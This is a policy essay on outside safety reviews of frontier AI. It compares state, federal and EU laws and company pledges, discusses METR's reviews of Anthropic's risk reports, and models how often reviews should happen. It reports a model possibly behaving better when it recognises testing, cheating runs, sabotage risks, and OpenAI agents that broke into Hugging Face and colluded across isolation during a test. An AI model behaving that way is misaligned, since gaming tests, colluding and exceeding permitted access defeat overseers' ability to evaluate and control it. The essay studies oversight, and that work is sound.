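AB 1405 creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). According to Mondaq, an audit report must include the audit's scope and objectives, results with supporting documents, remediation measures for the deficiencies found, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, the audit's limits, and a signed statement of compliance. The remediation measures are closer to a dam reviewer's recommendations than anything in the Illinois Act is, because they must address particular faults.

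AB 1405 places its duties on the auditor. The auditor gives the report to the company, and an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general. A company that receives the report and changes nothing has not violated AB 1405. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could later find out what the company knew.

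The law also prohibits auditors from evaluating their own prior work. If California ever requires follow-up audits, it will have to specify whether this rule bars the original auditor from checking the previous year's remediation measures.

SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) adds a voluntary tier. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as *independent verification organisations*. The agency must consider their technical staff, their independence from the companies they assess and how they handle conflicts of interest, and it must write procedures for suspending them. Each organisation reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but doesn't have to report what it found at the companies it audited.

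Hiring such an organisation is explicitly voluntary under SB 813. The incentive to hire one comes from the audit's possible effect on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq describes the meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An audit could presumably also count against a company if it found the fault that later caused the harm and the company did not fix it. That risk may be the strongest reason in Californian law to act on an auditor's findings, but the clause is too new for any court to have settled the point.

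Another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version of SB 813 that defined a covered audit as either a check on compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The final version keeps only the compliance check. The designated organisations will still need expertise in risk, so they could carry out a full safety review if somebody commissioned one.

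### The governor's order

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some of their deadlines. The criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than originally required. Mondaq gives two dates for the opening of the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Both are more than a year before the statute's deadline of 1 January 2029, when the ban on unregistered audits still takes effect.

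The order also told the agency to consult national experts and send recommendations to the governor's office by 16 November 2026 on whether four further measures would be feasible and effective:

- stationing verification organisations inside frontier developers' offices;
- having them verify the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which the government would verify;
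- wider incident reporting that covers loss of control over a model.

Compulsory verification of frameworks and risk assessments would make California's requirements roughly as strong as Illinois's, and perhaps stronger, since verifying a risk assessment requires looking at the risk. Reviewers stationed on site could watch a company carry out a recommendation, which an auditor who visits once a year can't do. Wider reporting would undo part of the late amendment to SB 53. But the order calls only for advice, which doesn't bind developers.

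### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the scheme, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the Act does not require an annual audit, so it produces no outside recommendations for developers to answer.

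Congress has passed no comparable law, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. Among the bills before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would come closest to a public safety review. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Other proposals would override state AI laws. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

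If the federal government adopts rules that are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's and include independent audits, the state can designate them, and developers can then comply with the federal rules instead. A federal law that required only transparency would therefore leave the Illinois audit requirement in place, unless Congress chose to override it.

### The European Union

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because they all generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. This fairly describes a developer's routine duties in Europe, but the European Commission, through its AI Office, also has powers over individual models that no US state has.

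The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to meet them for older models.

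The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. The Code's chapter on safety and security comes closer to a periodic review than anything in the American laws. A signatory must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months. It must also give the AI Office a report on each model that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. It must update this report when something seriously undermines the explanation and, for its most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI's promise to reconsider its safety reports every six months matches this rule.

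Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through this process, or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. They must tell the AI Office whether outside input influenced their decision to release the model, but they don't have to answer each of the evaluators' recommendations in writing. A separate EU law does require large online platforms to give their auditors such answers.

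Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a developer's documents don't show whether the developer has complied or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer its own commitments, and the Commission can make them binding. This is the closest equivalent in AI law to FERC's approval of a dam owner's response plan.

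The Commission has been able to use these powers and impose fines since August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois.

The weakness of the European system is that everything beyond self-assessment depends on the Commission deciding to act, so the Commission may go years without evaluating a particular model. The Act also sets no deadline for checking that a developer has kept a binding commitment, although the AI Office has a general power to monitor compliance.

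### The laws side by side

| Law | Who reviews | Who must respond to recommendations | Who checks the response | What happens if nothing is done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | A third party audits compliance every year from 2028 | Nobody; the developer only has to publish and send out the redacted report | Nobody; the next auditor may look but doesn't have to | No penalty for ignoring a recommendation; up to $1 million for breaking the framework, then up to $3 million |
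| California SB 53 | The developer | Nobody; the law produces no outside recommendations | Nobody | Up to $1 million for breaking the framework |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | An outside auditor, if the company hires one | Nobody | Nobody | No penalty for the company; the audit may matter in a lawsuit |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody; the law produces no outside recommendations | Nobody | Up to $1 million for breaking the law, then up to $3 million |
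| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, with outside evaluators for some models; the Commission if it chooses | The developer, once the Commission requires measures | The AI Office, with no fixed date | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |

### The argument over compulsory audits

State Representative Daniel Didech, who supports the Illinois law, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel at the signing. He said governments had built safeguards for those technologies rather than banning them or leaving them alone, according to the Daily Herald, which also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the bill. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, argued for putting safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe happens. In California, the head of the Transparency Coalition,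 which campaigned for AB 1405, compared AI audits to financial ones. He told a committee that business wouldn't work without audited accounts, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises legislative hearings.

An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft until the airline has repaired it, so the comparison with air travel supports a stronger law than the one Illinois passed. The Illinois audit is closer to a financial audit, in which the auditor mainly reports whether the accounts are reliable, and investors and lenders decide how to respond. It would work similarly if customers, insurers or the attorney general reacted to bad reports. But a company that pays for a model can't easily price the risk that the model will help somebody build a weapon, and most of the people such a weapon would harm aren't customers.

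The main objection is that the auditing profession isn't ready. BSA, a software industry group, opposed SB 813, arguing that a state scheme for verification organisations was premature while AI assurance methods are still developing, and that the bill had too few safeguards to ensure the organisations were competent. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to AB 1405 on similar grounds, telling the committee that auditing has no objective standards and that a registry without them would "breed distrust". Neither bill requires companies to have an audit, so the argument should apply even more strongly to the Illinois Act, which does. That Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of these exist for frontier AI safety.

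This objection is weaker against a compliance audit than against a full safety review. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised even if the science of AI risk is unsettled. Judging whether those tests were good enough is much harder, and the critics have a point there. The Illinois audit's narrow scope probably makes it workable by 2028, but it also leaves the developer to decide the more important question of whether the tests are good enough.

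Compulsory audits also cost money. In Illinois, the developer has to hire the auditor, and large developers share the state's costs of administering the Act. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 describes an enrolment fee for auditors, capped at the state's reasonable administrative costs. Auditors would probably pass such a fee on to their clients. These costs would be hardest on smaller companies, but the Illinois audit requirement doesn't cover them. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue can afford a yearly audit but may have trouble finding enough qualified people to do one.

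AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Transparency is compatible with audits, and SB 315 requires both. AEI's argument counts against writing particular tests into law. It counts less against requiring developers to answer their reviewers in writing, because that requirement can stay the same while the recommendations change.

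Lawyers disagree about how much the states' laws conflict. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because their laws largely agree and developers sell the same models everywhere. The firm's view looks right for frameworks and incident reports, where Illinois copied most of California's text. Only Illinois requires audits for now, but this may not burden companies much. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept audits done for substantially similar requirements where practicable, so a developer may be able to use one Illinois audit in both states.

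## What AI companies have promised, and outside reviews so far

No American law requires frontier AI developers to respond to an outside reviewer's recommendations, so for now any response depends on what the company has promised and how it treats the reviewers it lets in. Anthropic has published its promises in enough detail to compare them with the dam rules. It has also let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, review two of its 2026 risk assessments in depth.

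### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic promised in early versions to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this promise with narrower commitments. For example, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if the company clearly leads its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

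The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and the riskier of those it uses only internally. Each report describes the threats, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also describe noteworthy changes in the safeguards since the previous report. This is close to a periodic safety review, except that Anthropic's own experts write the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help govern the company, usually learn of the decision afterwards.

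An external review is compulsory only if a Risk Report meets both of these conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must have concluded that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress is doubling in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", so that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with Anthropic's conclusions.

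Anthropic can therefore publish a heavily redacted report on a model below the capability threshold without any outside review. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. In July 2026 it clarified that the speed test isn't met if AI tools greatly accelerate research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress constant. That makes some sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it also means Anthropic could depend heavily on its models for research before a review was required.

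Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

Anthropic's written terms for external reviewers are good. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They see almost the whole report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments must recommend ways to reduce the risks, and they can publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. However, they receive the report at about the same time as the board, usually after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the external review earlier.

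The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to answering the recommendations. About once a year the company hires a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that reviewer can't hold it to a commitment that isn't in the policy. Anthropic goes further in its advice to the industry, saying that third parties should eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. It says competition prevents it from committing to all of its industry-wide recommendations alone. Competition is a serious reason not to pause alone, but a much weaker reason not to reply to a reviewer in writing.

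On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) discloses four of its own lapses from the policy's first year, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. In three of the four cases, the remedy included changing the policy. After the late tests, for example, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six so that its teams wouldn't have to rush. That may have been right, but an outsider might have asked whether the company should have hired more testers instead.

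### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

Like the on-site reviewers in Newsom's order, embedded evaluators could watch a company carry out its repairs, but giving them access doesn't oblige the company to act on their findings. Their effectiveness depends largely on whether the company can remove them and whether they can publish without its permission. Both terms are easier to settle in a contract before the evaluators report anything unwelcome.

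### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Trump called it "morally binding", but the Bloomberg reporter Eastland points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight.

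The companies agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). After officials met the companies again on 3 December, the White House announced the deadlines listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
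| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
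| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord |

The White House described the December plan as "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls", as quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The companies therefore have until the end of December to announce how and when they will introduce these controls, but the controls don't have to be working by then.

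Under the accord, the internal team and the board committee must both make sure the company fixes its problems, while the external auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company therefore checks its own fixes, although an outsider helps find the problems. An independent board committee may well be tougher than the managers who run the controls, but its members are still directors of the company they are judging.

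Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who started immediately would have few agreed standards to work from. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. None of the four commitments involves publishing the auditor's findings or sending them to a public body. The public may not learn what these auditors recommended until the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

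Trump announced the federal Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is supposed to coordinate policy and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. It could list in that report which companies had met their deadlines, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them.

AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that some signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the accord a significant positive step. The strongest point in its favour may be political, because the administration has now, according to Eastland, endorsed the use of third-party evaluators.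 Administration officials had previously distrusted the groups best suited to review frontier models, partly because of their ties to the effective altruism movement, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The accord also states that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law.

### METR's review of the sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined one of Anthropic's risk assessments. Early the next year, METR reviewed its successor, in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by quietly doing bad work on safety research or by hiding weaknesses in code that future models could use.

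METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a three-week review by a small team. The team received the unredacted report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and a draft of an internal critique. They discussed these with Anthropic's staff on Slack and asked for more information on over two dozen points. The review began on 11 February, a day after Anthropic announced that it was publishing the report, when the model was already in public use. METR sent a draft review on 25 February, received a revised report on 3 March and submitted its updated review the next day.

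METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two main doubts about the evidence. It thought Opus 4.6 might recognise when Anthropic was testing it and therefore behave better in tests than in use, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, but warned that it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

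The other doubt was about Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a junior researcher, which was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic counted all 16 as answering no, but five had first answered that this was likely within three months or already possible, and Anthropic had gone back to them to discuss it. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them to change their answers.

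METR also noticed that the new report no longer listed an assumption the 2025 report had relied on, that no major AI developer other than Anthropic used a Claude model at scale. The assumption mattered because a competitor might have weaker safeguards and give the model more chances to sabotage its work. A reviewer who hadn't read the earlier report could easily have missed the omission, so there is some value in having the same reviewer return. METR's updated review still lists the omission as a significant issue, which suggests that Anthropic had not restored the assumption by 3 March.

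The review ends with nine recommendations. Among other things, METR wanted Anthropic to:

- expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%;
- use several different AI models, ideally with human checks, for important reviews, so that they don't all miss the same problem;
- find a more rigorous way than the survey to rule out dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's draft and questions. METR then dropped two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that the two had already settled privately. All nine issues concerned the report's reasoning or information, so Anthropic could deal with them by editing the report, whereas expanding the monitoring would have meant changing how the company works. METR's review records no reply to the nine recommendations.

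METR withdrew or downgraded some other objections because of what Anthropic told it in private. For instance, Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and METR wanted to know why before treating this as good news. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause, but the explanation isn't public. METR did clearly label the cases where it relied on Anthropic's word.

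### METR's review of the automated research section

METR's next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was narrower, covering one part of the first Risk Report under the new policy. In that part, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR received a non-public supplement with an internal review, the survey questions and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. The work ran from 6 March to 27 April, more than twice as long as the sabotage review.

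Anthropic relied on the same survey, and this time METR saw the questions. Employees had to estimate the chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest answer available was less than 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. METR also objected that ruling out full automation wasn't enough, because progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people only set the direction.

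METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but didn't think the report established it, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own test results and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating an important field of research. Evidence from public use helps reassess a system already in use, but it isn't available before release. It is also less reliable for ruling out rare failures, since the Oroville Dam spillway was in use for almost 50 years before it broke.

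This time, Anthropic was expected to respond by correcting its text, but it hadn't yet done so. It had reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five employees had never directly answered the key question. METR called this a significant issue, then wrote a second version of its review that left the issue out, assuming Anthropic would fix the text. In its announcement of 8 May, METR (2026) told readers to use the original version and promised a further review if Anthropic's actual changes affected its opinions. Publishing both versions kept the original finding on record, though waiting for the correction would have been simpler.

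METR recommended adding a "very unlikely" (below 1%) answer option, surveying more people, and wording the questions more neutrally. It also suggested tracking other signs of faster progress, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later disclosed, in August, that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on conversations with contractors for about eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A fuller review might have missed this too, because a reviewer who reads about a filter doesn't necessarily check where it is running. But a reader who knew only that METR had reviewed "the Risk Report" could easily have assumed that an outside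 reviewer had looked at this area.

### Other outside work in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March, compared the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, in particular the risk that agents would start operating outside the company's control. METR stated that the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Readers of a public report can't tell what redactions have removed, so other reviewers should make a similar statement.

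The outside reports on the Hugging Face incident were investigations of a single event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 26 August OpenAI published its own account, and the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research published theirs. METR found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and cooperated, apparently to understand how the test scored them. According to Axios, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its training and a rewrite of its safety rules eight days before these reports. Neither step was therefore a public reply to the outside investigators, and OpenAI will have to show separately what it did about their findings.

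### Which jobs the outsiders held

In METR's two reviews of Anthropic, the company made the original assessment and chose what to put in it. METR looked for weaknesses in that assessment and did some testing of its own. Anthropic also decided what to do about the findings and made the changes.

METR read the revised sabotage report and confirmed that certain objections no longer applied. When it released that review, METR (2026) also promised to publish an update if the public version differed in ways that changed its opinions. An outsider therefore checked Anthropic's changes to the report, but neither review records an outside check of changes to Anthropic's safeguards or working practices. The review published in May could have included one, but it covered a different document and didn't go through the nine recommendations from March, whereas a dam reviewer would have had to.

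Anthropic could also veto publication of both reviews. It didn't use the veto, and its checks before publication led METR to reword only one minor point. METR wants companies in future reviews to have only the right to redact sensitive information. Anthropic did allow METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This was a useful safeguard, because people would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked a review that METR had already announced.

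Outsiders can check for themselves whether Anthropic has followed some of METR's recommendations. Anyone with access to a released model can test whether it still cheats, as METR did with Opus 4.6. Checking whether the monitoring of Claude Code still covers 10% or has come closer to 100% requires access to Anthropic's internal systems.

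## How often to review, and what should force an early review

More frequent reviews can be shallower because reviewers usually have less time for each one. Dam owners bring in reviewers every five years, Illinois will require yearly audits, and Anthropic writes a Risk Report every three to six months. A simple model helps compare these schedules.

### How long a fault lasts

Suppose a fault appears in a system at a random time and reviews take place every T months. Each review finds the fault with probability q, and the operator then takes d months to repair it.

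On average, the fault waits half an interval, T/2, for its first review. Finding it takes 1/q reviews on average, so it survives another 1/q − 1 full intervals after the first review. The average life of the fault is therefore:

T/2 + T(1/q − 1) + d = T(1/q − 1/2) + d

If repairs take four months (d = 4), the formula gives these results:

| Months between reviews (T) | Chance of finding the fault (q) | Average life of the fault |
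| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.9 | 11.3 months |
| 12 | 0.5 | 22 months |
| 6 | 0.9 | 7.7 months |
| 6 | 0.5 | 13 months |
| 3 | 0.5 | 8.5 months |
| 3 | 0.25 | 14.5 months |

A thorough yearly review therefore does better than a half-yearly one that finds only half the faults. Half-yearly reviewers would have to find about 58% of them to match it. Cutting the repair time from four months to two also reduces how long a fault lasts, by about as much as holding the thorough review every nine months instead of every twelve.

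AI companies face this trade-off in practice. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that a audit of one system over a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a longer audit that also examines the company's practices might cost $1 million or more. A developer could therefore buy two or three of the lighter audits for the price of the deeper one. Nobody seems to have measured q for either kind, but a regulator could estimate q by planting known faults in a copy of a system and counting how many the reviewers find.

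The formula assumes that misses are independent, meaning that one review missing a fault doesn't make the next more likely to miss it. The misses at Oroville weren't independent, because reviewers relied on earlier reports. If each of the eight reviews had had an independent 50% chance of finding the weak spillway, the chance of all eight missing it would have been only 1 in 256. AI reviewers could also miss the same faults because they share the same tests or the same idea of what can go wrong.

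Faults can last much longer on average when reviews repeatedly miss the same ones. Suppose half the faults are easy, with a 90% chance of discovery at each review, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Reviewers find 50% of new faults at the first attempt, just as they would if every fault had a 50% chance. But under half-yearly reviews the easy faults last about 8 months and the hard ones 61, so the average is 34 months instead of 13. If the reviewers have no chance of finding some faults, those faults last until something breaks. Repeating the same review more often does little to find such faults, so some reviews should use new methods or start again from the original evidence.

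### What changes in a year

AI researchers often measure progress by a model's *task horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says this horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so a developer whose best model handled two-hour tasks at one yearly review would have one handling sixteen-hour tasks at the next. The estimate is uncertain, partly because METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. At the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025, the horizon would grow a little over threefold in a year.

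An eightfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete can make last year's tests useless, especially where the safety case depends on what the model can't do. It doesn't necessarily mean the model is eight times as dangerous.

The best models also lose their lead quickly. On 7 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. By 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken both.

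Most of the growth in task horizons comes from new models, so yearly reviews of a single model would miss most of it.

### One model, a family of deployments or the whole developer

A single model is the easiest thing to define and test, and *Certified Safe* (2024) uses it as the unit of certification. The proposal is based on how the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft types. An AI regulator would authorise a large training run and agree with the developer on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. A model that passed would receive a deployment card stating the legal conditions of use, and "instructions for continued safety" setting out the measures required after release.

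Reviewing each model separately works well for deciding whether to release it, but less well for periodic review. A developer may replace a model before its first yearly review, whereas an aircraft type stays in service for decades. The developer could also close a recommendation by retiring the model, even if the successor has the same fault.

The next larger unit is a family of deployments that share a line of models, safeguards and permissions, such as all the versions of a coding agent. Recommendations would then carry over from one model to the next. Reviewers would also examine the product as people use it, including its filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues point out that turning on a tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model can change the risk substantially. They call it an *abstraction error* when an auditor tests one part or version and draws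 conclusions about the whole. For months, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters didn't run on contractors' conversations. A reviewer who tested only the public product might have seen the filters pass every test and wrongly concluded that they covered all conversations.

Some risks don't belong to any one model family. A developer may protect its public service well but store its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, less securely. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the public service's safeguards. Companies also use models internally that they never release. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, though they admit this is hard.

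The scheduled review is best done for the whole developer, provided that the report gives each important model family a separate chapter with its own recommendations. Without separate chapters, reviewers would be tempted to skim, as probably happened at Oroville. An early review can usually cover just the affected family, and evaluations should be done on individual model versions.

### Triggers for an early review

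A developer may release several models between two yearly reviews, so some events have to start a review on their own. At least five kinds are worth writing into the rules:

| Trigger | Example | Who is likely to know first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major new version | The developer replaces the model behind its chatbot | Operator |
| New tools or permissions | A coding agent can now install software without asking | Operator |
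| Serious incident | An agent breaks into another company's system | Operator or victim |
| Failed safeguard | A new jailbreak works, or a filter turns out to be off | Operator or outside researchers |
| New threat evidence | An attack on one company's model works on similar models | Regulator or other developers |

The last three are fairly easy to recognise, but the first two require somebody to decide when a change is big enough to force a review. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has drawn this line for nuclear power stations, as its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* describes. A plant's owner may make many changes without asking, but needs approval in advance for any change that meets at least one of eight criteria. Four of them cover changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of accidents or equipment failures. Others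 cover changes that could cause a new type of accident, or that depart from the method of analysis behind the original safety case.

AI developers could use similar questions. "More than minimal" would be hard to apply to a language model, but the question about new types of accident works well. For example, an agent that gains access to users' email can cause harm that a review of the chatbot didn't cover. The question about methods would help identify cases where a developer replaced a difficult safety test with an easier one. Brundage and colleagues caution that experts haven't agreed on how large a change in capability should require a new assessment.

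Nuclear owners apply the eight criteria themselves, so they have a reason to call a change routine. They must report the changes they made without approval at least every two years, and NRC inspectors check a sample. Two years is far too long for AI. A monthly list of changes, spot-checked by the reviewer, would take little work.

The rules also have to specify who may declare a trigger. The operator should be required to declare one when a listed event occurs. The reviewer should be able to declare one when the evidence behind its last conclusions no longer holds. The regulator should be able to declare one for any reason, and for every developer at once. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC used a similar power to make US plant owners reassess their earthquake and flood hazards with up-to-date methods. Employees and outside researchers could submit evidence and receive a written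 answer. Only the regulator should be able to cancel a trigger, since the operator has the most to gain from cancelling it. Where no regulator has these powers, the developer's contract with its reviewer would have to include them.

Too many triggers for early review would exhaust the reviewers. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an advocacy group that follows nuclear safety, counted 91 "near misses" from 2010 through 2015, or about 15 a year. It defines a near miss as an event or discovery that leads the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to send a special inspection team, and each investigation takes many weeks. AI systems change much more often than reactors, so the threshold for an early review matters more for them.

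Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that severity should decide when a problem goes to regulators, so one grave incident would be enough but many minor ones might not be. Counts are a poor guide because they rise with use and with better reporting. The Stanford AI Index, which they cite, recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025. But they also want regulators to combine minor reports, since some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up slowly. A review trigger for unusual patterns of minor reports would cover these cases.

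Triggers for early review can considerably shorten the average life of a fault. Suppose half of all faults trigger an early review as soon as they appear, and the review finds them within a month. If repairs take four months, these faults last five months. The others wait for the thorough yearly review and last 11.3 months. The average is about 8 months, almost as good as holding the full review twice a year. Triggers don't help with faults that nobody notices, so an early review shouldn't postpone the scheduled one. If it did, a developer could put off the full review indefinitely by requesting narrow ones.

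### The case for continuous oversight

Many countries carry out a full safety review of each nuclear plant about every ten years. The United States doesn't, and its Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives several reasons.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with problems as they arise. Resident inspectors work at every plant, regional teams visit, and NRC staff study accidents and new research from around the world. If they find something important, the NRC can change the rules or order an owner to act. When the commissioners wrote the 1995 rule on renewing licences, they decided that everyday oversight should handle problems with a plant's current operation, without waiting for the renewal. A review every ten years might encourage people to leave such problems until the next review.

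The NRC also inspects plants more when they perform worse, whereas a fixed schedule would treat good and bad plants the same. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, it reviews each plant's performance every quarter, using inspection findings and measurements that owners report. Owners also get some predictability, because the NRC must normally justify a new requirement for an existing plant as necessary for adequate protection or as a substantial improvement worth its cost.

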